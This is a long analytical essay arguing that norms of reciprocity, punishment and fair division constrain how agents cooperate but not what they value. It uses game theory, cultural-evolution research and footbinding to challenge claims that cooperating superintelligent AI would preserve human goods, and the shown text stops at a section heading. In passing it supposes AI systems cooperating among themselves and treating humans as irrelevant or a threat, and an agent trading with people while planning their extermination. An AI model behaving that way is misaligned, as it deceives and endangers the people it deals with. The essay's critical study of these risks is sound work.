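# What cooperation leaves open: why norms of reciprocity, fairness and trade do not say what is worth valuing

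## The claim that cooperation has a form but no object

Cooperation, in game theory and moral philosophy, is joint action from which every participant gains. People sustain it with rules such as keeping promises, returning favours, dividing proceeds fairly and trading only by consent. Economists, biologists and philosophers have worked out in some detail how such rules arise and why people keep them. One view is that the rules do not also settle what is worth wanting, because they describe only the form of cooperation, and its object comes from whatever aims the participants bring to it. This bears on a current dispute about artificial intelligence (AI), because several writers expect very intelligent machines to learn to cooperate, and infer that such machines would preserve what people care about.

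An early case comes from the first book of Plato's *Republic*, translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930). The sophist Thrasymachus claims that injustice is stronger and more profitable than justice. He has in mind men who can subdue whole cities. Socrates asks him whether a city, an army or a band of robbers could accomplish anything if its members wronged one another, and Thrasymachus admits that it could not. Socrates concludes that unjust men who carried out a common plan must have had some justice among them. This justice kept them from turning on each other while they attacked their victims, so he says they were only "half corrupted" by injustice.

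Socrates wants to show that injustice is weak, and he treats whether just people live better lives as a further question. But the robbers' justice doesn't make robbery good, and a gang that divides its loot honestly will probably rob more travellers than one that quarrels over it. Plato sees a remnant of something good in the gang's fair dealing. John Locke, whom Shorey quotes in his notes, thought that robbers keep these principles only as "rules of convenience" within their own communities, which doesn't prove that justice is innate. Leslie Stephen called a thief's loyalty to his gang a "spurious or class morality". On both Plato's account and Locke's, fair dealing works as well for robbing travellers as for defending a city.

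### The basic terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about what it prefers, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. A utility function gives each outcome a number, called the agent's payoff, which is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. Payoffs represent preferences without justifying them, so a high payoff for the robbers means only that they got what they wanted.

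When several agents choose at once, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can raise its own payoff by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be stable and still be bad for everyone in it. To compare outcomes, economists ask whether moving from one to another is a Pareto improvement, which leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off, each by its own preferences. Few real changes meet this standard. *Exploring Cooperation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of making the American tax code much simpler, which would help the public but is not a Pareto improvement because Intuit, which sells the tax software TurboTax, would lose business.

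A cooperative norm is a rule whose general observance leaves every party better off, by its own preferences, than if no one observed it. A party is an agent whose preferences count in the arrangement because the others gain from its consent. The robbers, but not the travellers, are parties to the robbers' rule about loot. Because each party's own preferences determine whether it is better off, one can apply the definition without approving of those preferences.

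Something has final value for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent wants it for what it leads to. Money usually has only instrumental value. Knowledge can have both, as it does for a chemist who enjoys understanding a reaction and also hopes to sell the product. Human goods are the things people value for their own sake, such as love, friendship, beauty, play, knowledge and conscious enjoyment.

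### Lives against paperclips

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why cooperation is hard. In its usual form, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells, each facing a year in prison. Testifying takes a year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds two years to the other's. Each prisoner therefore does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but if both testify, they each serve two years instead of the one they would have served if both had stayed silent.

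Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, thinks this version misleads people. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), he points out that the story works only if readers pretend to be entirely selfish, which hardly anyone can do. Most people feel some sympathy for the accomplice who stays silent and gets three years. Once the payoffs include that sympathy, a prisoner may prefer mutual silence to going free at the other's expense, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Sympathy belongs in the utility function, so a person who cooperates out of sympathy is getting what he already wanted.

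So Yudkowsky describes a case in which the other side gives humans nothing to sympathize with. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. Humans can produce the substance only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, which feels neither pleasure nor pain. It cares solely about the number of paperclips in its own universe and can use the same substance to make them. The two sides have never met and will never meet again. Each has one chance to defect by seizing an extra share of the substance, which destroys some of it, or to cooperate by leaving that share alone.

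| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | 0 lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives saved, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

If the paperclip maximizer cooperates, humans save three billion people by defecting and two billion by cooperating. If it defects, they save one billion by defecting and nobody by cooperating. Either way, defecting saves a billion more people. The maximizer's payoffs are the same but in paperclips, so it also gains one by defecting, whatever the humans do. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, saving a billion more people and producing one more paperclip.

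Yudkowsky chose the figures to provoke indignation, since it seems monstrous to give up a billion lives so that another agent may have two paperclips. Most readers will feel that humans ought to have all of the substance. The maximizer has no such thought, and the dilemma does not need it to have one. Yudkowsky's advice is to look past the friendly label "mutual cooperation", because a reader who finds that outcome good in itself has not yet seen why the problem is difficult. (He also believes that two rational agents can sometimes reach mutual cooperation in a single encounter. That is a claim about how they choose, and it leaves their aims where they were.)

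The case suggests a general procedure, the substitution test, in which we replace what an agent wants with something else, keep the payoff numbers, and see whether the cooperative norm changes. Suppose that a murderous regime takes the humans' place and wants the substance as a poison. It ranks outcomes by how many of its own subjects it can kill, with three billion deaths at the top and none at the bottom. Every number in the table stays the same. Each side still does better by defecting, whatever the other does, both still lose if both defect, and the norm that would prevent that loss is still "leave the extra share alone". But an onlooker's opinion of the bargain reverses. The norm refers to the substance, which both sides want as a means, but not to what either side wants it for.

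The test is limited because it holds the numbers fixed, and some substitutions necessarily change them. If the maximizer instead wanted as few humans as possible to survive, every outcome that was better for one side would be worse for the other. The table would then contain no Pareto improvements, and the two sides would have nothing to cooperate about. Passing the test therefore shows that a norm applies equally to objects that yield the same pattern of gains and losses. It does not show how many objects yield a pattern suitable for cooperation, which depends on facts about the world.

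A more basic objection is that the test assumes an agent could have any aims at all. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks this assumption as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence could in principle pursue any goal. Classical decision theory makes the same assumption when it represents what an agent knows and what it wants as independent variables. The paper argues that in living things knowledge and values evolved together, both serving the organism's drive to survive and grow, and that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is therefore highly unrealistic. If this is right, we should expect a narrower range of agents, but the norm in Yudkowsky's table stays the same. Organisms that share a drive to survive and grow still want very different things, as a cuckoo and the warbler whose nest it uses do.

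### A defender's own example

The separation between norms and aims also appears in the work of people who hope that cooperation will make AI safe. In a series of essays on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, DeLesley Hutchins builds on a theory of human morality by the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry. Curry argues in *Morality as Cooperation* that human morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation, which the mathematics of non-zero-sum games (games in which all players can gain together) can identify. Hutchins extends this idea from human social life to any group of intelligent agents.

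Hutchins (2024), in *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, imagines a group that includes three agents. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips and will kill or subjugate anyone in its way. Another wants profit, which it earns by selling at prices the buyers accept. A third wants to preserve biodiversity by any non-violent means. Hutchins lists the agents' objectives (paperclips, profit and biodiversity) separately from their moral codes (none, consensual trade and non-violence). A moral code in his sense limits the actions an agent will take, but doesn't prescribe any particular action or goal.

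Hutchins calls the paperclip agent evil, but he has no complaint against paperclips and does not rank biodiversity above them in advance. He objects to the agent's code, which permits killing and subjugation and could not serve as a rule for everyone. The agent can therefore stop being evil by adopting a better code, without changing its objective. The other two codes also need correcting, because consensual prices do not rule out monopoly or the sale of addictive drugs, and non-violence does not rule out theft. After these corrections, Hutchins expects a common code that gives each agent as much room to pursue its own objective as respect for the others allows. The paperclip agent then makes as many paperclips as it can without interfering with profit. He adds that the profit agent may sell it steel while the biodiversity agent "looks on helplessly from the sidelines".

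Hutchins makes that last remark in passing and does not seem to notice how damaging it is. In this ending nobody attacks the biodiversity agent or steals from it, and the steel is traded at a price both sides accept. Biodiversity still fares badly, presumably because mines and mills take land that the agent does not own. Everyone can fully follow a cooperative code while one party's final value is lost, and nothing in the example rules out the same outcome for love or art.

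### From cooperation to human goods

The hope that cooperation will lead intelligent machines to share human values has several recent versions. In the series' opening essay, *Morality as Cooperation Part I*, Hutchins suggests that if some moral values are universal, an artificial general intelligence (a system with abilities at or above the human level across many domains) might work out human-aligned values on its own. *Golden Rule and AGI*, a short essay on a personal website, proposes that treating others as one would like to be treated becomes a stable strategy for sufficiently intelligent agents who interact over time. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral norms to the streamlined bodies that sharks and dolphins evolved separately. On this view, any sufficiently intelligent social being is likely to arrive at certain norms because they are stable strategies that cooperation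 and survival require. The argument from convergence has the following steps.

1. Agents with different aims can usually each get more of what they want by cooperating than by fighting.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent will recognise this and adopt norms that secure the gains.
3. These norms will resemble familiar parts of human morality, such as bans on killing and theft and a demand for honesty.
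4. Superintelligent agents, whose abilities far exceed those of any human, will therefore cooperate with one another and with people.
5. Human goods will therefore survive.

Critics can attack any of the first four steps. Hutchins himself warns in *Morality as Cooperation Part III* that AI systems might cooperate mainly among themselves and come to see humans as irrelevant or as a threat. But even if steps 1 to 4 are all true, step 5 does not follow, because it introduces love, play and knowledge, while the earlier steps concern only aims in general and the norms that reconcile them.

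The jump is easy to miss because the word "values" covers both rules of conduct and things people want for their own sake. Hutchins expects any universal code to include liberty, property, honesty, enforcement and a prohibition on harming others, which are all rules of conduct. He expects societies to attach no moral judgement to preferences that make no difference to a group's survival, such as a taste for chocolate or vanilla. He does not discuss whether music or friendship would count as such a preference, but on his theory that depends on whether they help a group to survive.

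Sekatskaya makes the same move within a paragraph. Her example of a convergent norm is the rule against killing members of one's own group, which any social species is likely to adopt because groups without it tend to die out. She concludes from such norms that certain values are better for the flourishing of any agent and "therefore sufficient for alignment", that is, for agreement between what an AI system pursues and what people value. But a rule against killing group members falls far short of such agreement. Elsewhere she also requires a moral sense with a robust disposition to care for humanity, which an AI might inherit from earlier models trained on human writing. Such a disposition would have an object, but it would have come from the training. She also describes a second route, in which an AI discovers the moral sense because it is rational to do so, but the only reason she gives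 there for acquiring it is the need to cooperate.

A defender can try to supply the missing premise. Perhaps human goods need no help from the machines, because people who keep their liberty and a share of the resources will go on loving, playing and finding things out. The survival of human goods would then depend on people remaining parties to the cooperation, with enough to live on. Or perhaps cooperation requires some of these goods, or agents gradually come to want them by cooperating. Each of these claims may be true, but each needs evidence beyond the fact that cooperation is advantageous.

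The economist Robin Hanson accepts the gap and is not troubled by it. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he argues that in the long run it matters most to have a mutually acceptable law that keeps the peace and permits advantageous dealings, and matters less to agree on the right values. He would tolerate a wide range of values in capable robots that obey the law. One reader replied that engineers who can make a robot value obedience to law have no evident reason not to give it other values too. The reply has some force against Hanson's priorities, but it also rests on his assumption that a robot's makers could install respect for law separately from its other values.

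### Three strengths of the thesis

Writers who say that cooperation leaves values open may be making claims that differ greatly in strength, and readers can easily mistake evidence for a modest claim as support for a bold one.

The weak thesis is that cooperative norms do not single out one set of things to value. Two groups that keep the same norm but care about different things are enough to establish it. Refuting it would require deriving a particular list of final values from the requirements of cooperation alone. If the weak thesis is true, step 5 does not follow logically from step 4, though cooperation could still make the survival of human goods likely without entailing it.

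The middle thesis is that cooperative norms fit almost any set of values that leaves room for mutual gain. It therefore depends partly on how many sets of values leave such room. No such room exists with an agent that wants above all to harm the others, or with one that cannot bear to share the world with anyone. If such agents are rare, they do not threaten the thesis. It would be in doubt if stable cooperation required much more, for instance that each agent want the others to flourish for their own sake. If the thesis holds, cooperating machines might care about almost anything, and confidence in step 5 would have to come from elsewhere.

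The strong thesis is that cooperative norms carry no information about what is valued. Someone who learned that a distant population keeps its promises, divides its harvests fairly and punishes murder would know no more than before about what its members live for. A single norm that did tell an outsider something about this would refute the thesis. The ban on murder is an obvious candidate, since it suggests that the members value their lives. A defender can answer that almost any aim requires an agent to stay alive, so the ban reveals a shared means but not the ends. The strong and middle theses differ on how far that answer applies, and on whether learning that a group's aims leave any room for mutual gain counts as information about value. If the strong thesis is right, learning that superintelligent agents had learned to cooperate should not change an estimate of whether they value love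 or art.

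## Reciprocity and punishment: how cooperation is kept up

Yudkowsky's humans and his paperclip maximizer meet only once, so neither can punish the other for defecting. Most people deal with the same partners repeatedly, and a partner who cheats may lose by it later. Reciprocity, the practice of answering good treatment with good and bad with bad, can then sustain cooperation. Larger groups also rely on punishment by people whom the cheat did not wrong. Both practices work well, but they can sustain nearly any pattern of conduct, including some that every participant would be better off without.

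### The dilemma repeated

Suppose the disease comes back every year, and each year the humans and the maximizer must share the substance again. Economists label the payoffs in Yudkowsky's table with letters. T (temptation) is 3, for defecting against a cooperator; R (reward) is 2, for mutual cooperation; P (punishment) is 1, for mutual defection; and S (the sucker's payoff) is 0, for cooperating with a defector.

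Each side also has a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. With δ = 0.9, saving a billion people next year counts as much as saving 900 million this year. δ can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round.

Now let each side follow a simple and severe strategy: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. A side that keeps cooperating receives R in every round, which is worth

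R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A side that cheats receives T once and P ever after, which is worth

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

A player who cheats gains one unit now and loses one unit in every later round, so the later losses match or outweigh the gain only if δ is at least one half. The threat to retaliate is credible because, once retaliation has begun, each side does best to defect for as long as the other does.

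*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) discusses a version of the dilemma with the same threshold. Below one half, constant defection is the only equilibrium. At one half, many others appear at once, including permanent cooperation backed by permanent retaliation.

The substitution test gives the same threshold for other aims. If the murderous regime takes the humans' place and counts deaths where they counted lives, T, R and P keep their values, so the regime will cooperate at the same level of patience. Counting single lives instead of billions also leaves the threshold unchanged, because it multiplies all three numbers by a billion and the ratio stays at one half. Strength of preference does matter. An agent that valued mutual cooperation at 2.8 instead of 2, nearly as much as successful cheating, would cooperate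 with δ as low as 0.1. The condition therefore depends on how much each side wants each outcome and how patient it is, but not on what the outcomes consist of.

### What patient agents can sustain

The same threat can sustain other patterns. Suppose both sides leave the extra share alone for four rounds, and in every fifth round only the humans take it. The humans then average (4 × 2 + 3)/5 = 2.2 per round and the maximizer (4 × 2 + 0)/5 = 1.6. The table lists this pattern and some others, with the lowest discount factor at which permanent retaliation keeps both sides to each pattern.

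| Who takes the extra share | Billion lives per round | Paperclips per round | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Humans alone, every fifth round | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Maximizer alone, every fifth round | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.75 |
| Both, in four rounds out of five | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| Both, in every round | 1 | 1 | any |

The maximizer accepts getting nothing every fifth round because the alternative is a permanent feud. It is most tempted to cheat in the round before it gets nothing, when it can still take 3. At δ = 0.75, cheating in that round brings 3 immediately and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 3 + 0.75/0.25 = 6. Keeping to the pattern is worth about 6.03.

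The averages (2.2, 1.6) and (1.6, 2.2) differ by 600 million human lives a year. Reciprocity supports either one equally well, and no move between them, or between either and (2, 2), is a Pareto improvement, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer any of the three. The fourth pattern, in which the two sides leave the extra share alone only once in five rounds, is wasteful because both would gain by moving to the first pattern. But a side that tries to move there alone, by leaving the extra share in a round when the other takes it, gets nothing that round.

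These patterns are instances of a general result that game theorists call the folk theorem, because they knew it well before anyone published a proof. Its statement needs two definitions. A player's minimax value, written v*ᵢ for player i, is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold it when it responds as well as it can. In the dilemma this is 1 for each side, because a side that always defects never gets less than 1, and an opponent that always defects never lets it have more. V is the set of average payoffs that the players can produce together, for instance by taking turns among outcomes. The theorem concerns the part of V in which everyone does better than the minimax value:

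V* = {v in V : vᵢ > v*ᵢ for every player i}.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player version, for each combination of payoffs in V* there is a threshold below 1 such that players whose patience, δ, exceeds it can sustain that combination as an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game. The equilibrium is also "subgame perfect", which means that neither player gains by departing from the strategy at any point, even during a punishment.

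In the two-player proof, punishment is temporary. After any deviation, both players hold each other to their minimax values for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original pattern. If either player breaks off the punishment early, it starts again from the beginning. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition, roughly that the group can vary each member's payoff separately, so that it can reward those who carried out a punishment.

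Real interactions eventually end. If both sides know which round is the last, they will defect in it, since no one can retaliate afterwards. They will therefore defect in the round before, and so on back to the start. But economists have shown that cooperation can survive in long finite games if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is irrational in certain ways, such as being committed to retaliating even when it harms them. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that, in two-player games, changing the kind of irrationality that players suspect brings back approximately the whole range of equilibria, however small the suspicion. A single prediction therefore depends on a fact about the agents, namely which kind of irrationality they are likely to suspect in one another.

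### The one aim that reciprocity rules out

V* is empty when the humans face the enemy described earlier, which wants as few humans as possible to survive, because its payoffs are the humans' payoffs with the sign reversed. The humans can guarantee themselves an average of 1 by always defecting, and the enemy can hold them to 1 by doing the same. Any arrangement that gave the humans more than 1 would give the enemy less than the −1 it can guarantee itself. Greater patience does not help, because no average payoffs are better for both than mutual defection. John von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this result to every two-player game in which the players rank outcomes, and lotteries over outcomes, in exactly opposite ways.

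This is a problem for the strong thesis that cooperative norms carry no information about what agents value. Someone who watches two agents exchange favours for years, each doing better than it could by fighting, learns that their preferences are not exactly opposed. If one is a human community that wants to survive, the observer can infer that the other does not aim solely at that community's extinction. This inference assumes that both sides understand the game. An agent planning to exterminate people later might trade with them in the meantime, and they would accept only because they did not know its plan. The observer also learns that both agents care to some degree about later rounds, so neither wants just one thing today and nothing afterwards.

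The strong thesis is therefore false as stated. Its replacement is not much weaker, because the information concerns how two rankings are related and leaves open what either ranks highest. The humans' perfect enemy could keep its agreements for centuries with a third agent that had no interest in humans. Perfect opposition is also a very demanding condition. If the enemy also wanted a few paperclips, or disliked wasting the substance, it might be able to strike some bargain with the humans, though perhaps an ugly one. The middle thesis already makes an exception for perfect enemies, so this case is not a counterexample to it.

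### Punishing those who do not punish

Reciprocity is hard to direct at one person in a large group. In a village of fifty that maintains an irrigation ditch, a farmer who stops digging because one neighbour shirked also harms the 48 who dug. Groups therefore punish only the offender, with fines, gossip, beatings or expulsion.

The anthropologists Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe a new difficulty that these measures raise. Punishers lose time and goodwill and are sometimes injured, while the whole group benefits from the better behaviour that follows. Villagers who dig but leave the punishing to others are therefore better off than those who do both. If people tend to imitate whoever is doing well, punishers should become rare and the shirking should return. Theorists call people who leave punishment to others second-order free riders.

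Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, proposed a remedy and recognized its drawback, which is that it can sustain behaviour other than cooperation. They modelled "moralistic" strategies, which follow the rule, punish people who break it, and also punish people who fail to punish. If being punished is harmful enough, a population of moralists can resist any newcomer who tries to save effort by breaking the rule or by not punishing. Fudenberg and Maskin also rely on the threat of punishing reluctant punishers, so that each level of enforcement depends on the next.

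A stripped-down calculation shows why the title has its parenthesis. Let a group have n members. Following the rule costs a member c, each punisher imposes a fine of p on an offender, and imposing a fine costs the punisher k. When everyone else is a moralist, a member who breaks the rule saves c and loses (n − 1)p. A member who follows the rule but refuses to fine an offender saves k and loses (n − 1)p. The arrangement is therefore stable if

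(n − 1)p > c and (n − 1)p > k.

Suppose the members of a group of twenty each fine anyone who breaks a rule, and anyone who fails to punish a rule-breaker. Following the rule costs 5, each fine takes 1 from the person punished, and imposing it costs the punisher 1. A member who breaks the rule loses 19 to save 5, and one who refuses to punish a rule-breaker loses 19 to save 1. Neither comparison includes the rule's benefit to the group, so a rule to carry a stone around the village every morning, which tires everyone, is as stable as a rule to share meat, which lets everyone eat better. Boyd and Richerson found that such "moralistic" strategies can stabilise any behaviour that is costly to the individual, whether or not it helps the group.

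The calculation applies only where moralists are already common. A lone moralist among nineteen offenders would have to pay to fine all nineteen without help, so the model is much better at explaining why a rule lasts than how it began. What the rule requires therefore depends heavily on history. Two villages with the same needs and temperament might punish different things, depending on what most people happened to be punishing when the custom took hold.

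Later models made enforcement easier to explain, but not more selective about which rules it upholds. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, start from evidence that people will punish at a loss to themselves, even when they will never meet the offender again. They point out that cooperating is a burden every time, while punishing is a burden only when somebody offends. Once nearly everyone complies, people willing to punish rarely have to, and they do almost as well as those who never would. Even weak forces can then keep them in the population, such as the slight tendency to copy the majority that Henrich and Boyd describe. But a rule about carrying stones also leaves few offenders once everyone obeys it, and people can copy a pointless majority habit as readily as a useful one.

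### An experiment with a wasteful rule

Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested whether real people would spend money to uphold a rule that made their group poorer. They adapted the public goods game, in which members of a group can keep their money or pay some of it into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. Normally, each unit paid in returns more than one unit to the group as a whole but less than one to the person who paid, so everyone gains if all contribute, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. Earlier experiments had found that players contribute more when they can fine one another.

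Abbink and colleagues lowered the return on contributions until the group gained nothing from them. In one version, each unit contributed gave 0.25 units to each of the four members, so the group broke even. In the other, it gave each member 0.2, so the group lost a fifth of what it put in. The subjects were 232 students in Melbourne, who played twenty rounds in 58 groups. Each round, they received 30 units and could contribute up to 20. In half of the groups, members could then spend one unit to deduct three from another member. The experimenters shuffled the players' labels between rounds so that nobody could take revenge on a particular person.

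| Return to the group per unit contributed | Average contribution with fines | Average contribution without fines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.7 |

Contributions started high and faded without fines but stayed up with them, and both differences are statistically significant. Of the 116 students who could fine others, 83 did so at least once. Those who contributed more than the average of their co-players imposed about two and a half times as many fines as those who contributed less, and received less than a third as many. When Abbink and colleagues later asked the students why they had fined people, they mostly mentioned fairness or raising contributions, and seldom spite.

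In the wasteful version, the groups with fines earned 10.8 units less per member over the whole game, under two per cent of the 600 units each member received. That figure exactly equals the loss from the extra contributions (2.7 units a round for twenty rounds, with a fifth of it lost), so it leaves out what the fines themselves destroyed. Every fine removed four units from the group, one from the punisher and three from the target, and fining was common enough that the fines probably reduced members' earnings more than the useless contributions did.

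The fines could still have been extortion by players who hoped to profit from others' contributions. To find out whether the students shared a norm, Abbink and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 115 subjects read the instructions for the wasteful version and rated how appropriate each contribution would be. Subjects earned a bonus for giving the most common rating, which encouraged them to report what they thought others believed. More than half rated a contribution of zero, the only choice that wasted nothing, "very socially inappropriate". The disapproval did not depend on whether the instructions mentioned fines. Among subjects who first saw a record of an earlier game with fines, those whose record contained more punishment condemned zero contributions more strongly.

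This only partly supports Boyd and Richerson's claim. The students seem to have brought an ordinary rule into the laboratory, such as "pay your share" or "be generous", rather than adopting an arbitrary one there. Such a rule does good almost everywhere else, but they applied it where it did harm. Abbink and colleagues cannot say which rule it was, or whether the students held it as a social norm or a private moral conviction. They also mention the view that evolution has limited the kinds of norm people readily adopt. So the experiment shows that fines can keep up a familiar rule when it no longer serves its purpose, but not that they could establish any rule whatever.

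Rewards, like fines, can increase wasteful contributions. In *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020) also had participants contribute to a pot that was inefficient for the group, and let some of them reward one another. Contributions rose when rewards were possible, even though contributing wasted the group's money.

### Footbinding

A harmful norm can also persist without anyone spending money to enforce it. For about a thousand years, families in China broke and bandaged the feet of girls from about the age of six to produce a pointed foot about four inches long. The treatment hurt for years, left women crippled and largely housebound, and by one estimate killed perhaps a tenth of the girls. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Mackie (1996) asks how such a harmful custom could last so long, even among people who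 disliked it, and then largely disappear within a generation.

Mackie treats footbinding as a convention, like driving on one side of the road. Parents wanted their daughters to marry well, and suitors' families had no reason to expect anything but bound feet while nearly all parents bound their daughters' feet. Parents who left a daughter's feet alone were therefore risking her marriage. Mackie thinks the custom began as a way for emperors and rich men to control large households of wives and concubines, and spread as lower-ranking families competed to marry their daughters into higher-ranking ones. By the end, most men were marrying one woman each and would have been better off with a healthy wife, but a family could not change the expectation by acting alone. The Manchu rulers of China banned footbinding in 1665, with severe penalties, but failed to stop it.

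Reformers succeeded against footbinding by having families pledge to give it up together. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Mackie argues that some number of families, k, would be better off if they all stopped binding at once, because their children could marry one another. Beyond a tipping point, t, natural feet become the better choice for everyone else too. A campaign about the harms of binding and the practice of other countries lowers both k and t, and once the organised group is larger than t, the remaining families follow. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, 99 per cent of girls had bound feet in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and none in 1919.

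The parents wanted good marriages for their daughters in 1889 and presumably still did in 1919. This is the substitution test in reverse, with the aim held fixed and the norm replaced. On Mackie's account, many families in Tinghsien valued marriage and were waiting for other families to stop footbinding. An outsider who knew only that every family there bound its daughters' feet might have wrongly concluded that they valued small feet above health.

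Scholars disagree about the causes of footbinding and its decline. The anthropologist Hill Gates, whose survey Mackie discusses, found that hardly any of her respondents remembered campaigns against it. She connects the custom with work such as spinning and weaving, which girls could do with bound feet, and its decline with cheap factory goods that made this work worthless. Mackie replies that the reformers may have influenced villagers indirectly, and that footbinding vanished more suddenly and permanently than a gradual economic change would suggest. Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, attribute the custom's rise to men's new opportunities to move up in society, which made women compete harder for the best husbands. They present archival evidence that footbinding was less common where families had more to lose by giving up women's labour. These explanations differ on why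 families did or didn't bind their daughters' feet, but all of them allow that families were caught in a competition few would have chosen.

The best evidence for Mackie's theory came later. He had taken female genital cutting in parts of Africa to be the same kind of convention, and had predicted that pledges could help to end it too. He then learned that villagers in Senegal, whose reformers had not read his article, had invented the pledge themselves and that it was spreading from village to village.

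Footbinding and the students' wasteful contributions don't fit the definition of a cooperative norm, because widespread compliance left people worse off by their own preferences. But the same expectations and penalties that uphold good norms upheld these. According to step 2 of the argument from convergence, intelligent agents adopt norms that secure the gains from cooperation. If a norm were stable among such agents, that would be evidence that each of them does best by complying as long as the others comply. It would be much weaker evidence that the norm is good for them, let alone for anyone else.

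### Artificial agents

Researchers have found similar effects in machines. In an early study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Raphael Köster and colleagues used simple agents that learned by trial and error to gather berries in a simulated world. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm came late enough that the agents had trouble connecting it with what they had eaten. They learned to avoid the berry more successfully when eating it was taboo and other agents punished those who did. When the researchers added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, the group did better still, because its members got more practice in enforcing rules.

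The silly rule was useful, which a defender of convergence could find somewhat reassuring. But its usefulness had nothing to do with the berry itself, so a taboo on a different harmless berry would presumably have worked equally well. The experimenters, rather than the agents, also chose what was forbidden.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, 2025) reports an experiment in which large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, settled on a convention themselves. The models met in pairs. Each chose a name from a list and was rewarded if its partner chose the same one. Nobody told them what to choose, and each could remember only its own recent encounters, yet whole populations came to use a single name. Some names won far more often than others, even when models tested alone showed no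 preference among them. A large enough minority that kept using a different name could convert everyone else. The experiment shows that a convention's content can be arbitrary, but only for the easy case in which the options mean nothing and the agents care only about matching. It also shows that one can't always predict a population's convention by examining its members one at a time.

*Position: Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) draws a related conclusion about much more capable systems. Developers mostly train AI systems as if the world around them stayed the same, but other agents adapt once a system is in use, so its training becomes a poor guide to the world it has helped to change. The paper infers that cooperation is a property of an equilibrium among agents, not an ability that can be added to a system. This conclusion rests on argument, not experiment.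 If it is right, step 2 of the argument from convergence is weaker than it looks, because a system's intelligence does not by itself determine which equilibrium it will reach, and the folk theorem suggests that there will be very many.

### Competition between groups

A group with a foolish rule should do worse than its neighbours. If such groups lose wars, shrink, or copy more successful rivals, foolish rules should become rarer, and the norms that remain should serve the groups that hold them. Defenders of convergence can therefore accept everything Boyd and Richerson say about a single village and still expect good norms to prevail eventually.

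Boyd and Richerson themselves hold a version of this view. Richerson et al. (2003) use the term "group selection" wherever there is heritable variation between units larger than the individual. Punishment and conformity help maintain this variation by keeping each group to its own customs and making newcomers adopt them. Selection can then favour some groups over others. Other researchers question both the theory and the evidence, but it would be surprising if competition between groups had no effect on which norms survive.

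Footbinding suggests that the effect can be very slow. The Manchus conquered China in the seventeenth century and banned footbinding. A group that opposed the harmful norm had decisively defeated a group that practised it, yet the norm continued for more than two centuries. Comparison with other countries did eventually help, because reformers told their compatriots that China was losing face in the world, but they still needed the pledges to turn embarrassment into a change of practice.

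Groups also adopt norms for reasons other than that the norms work. Cofnas (2018), in *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms*, objects that models in Boyd and Richerson's tradition leave out the power some people have to impose norms on others. A norm may then spread because it suits those who can enforce it. If Mackie is right about its origins, footbinding began this way, in the households of emperors.

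Even if competition between groups is fierce and quickly eliminates harmful norms, "harmful" here must mean harmful to a group's chances of surviving, growing, conquering or being copied, because only these effects influence which norms spread. A rule that makes members miserable but produces more soldiers will spread. So will one that makes a group better at robbing its neighbours. If two rules help a group compete equally well, competition does not favour the one that leaves its members more time for music.

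If a population has survived many generations of competition with other groups, an outsider can probably learn something from its norms about what keeps such populations going, and its members probably do not value things that would have destroyed it. This further qualifies the strong thesis, but it does not support step 5, the survival of human goods, and may count against it. Reciprocity and punishment alone leave agents free to spend their gains on anything they like, including art and play, but competition between groups penalises spending that brings no advantage. A people that gives half its harvest to festivals will have to gain something from them, such as loyalty or recruits, unless its neighbours happen to pose little threat.

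## Fairness: how the gains are divided

Threats of retaliation can hold the humans and the maximizer to any of several divisions of the gains, and the two sides disagree about which to adopt. People appeal to fairness to settle such disagreements, and since 1950 economists have tried to work out what a reasonable rule for dividing gains must look like. The best-known rules depend on what each side could get without the other and on how quickly its satisfaction rises with its share, but not on what it wants its share for.

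### Nash's bargaining problem

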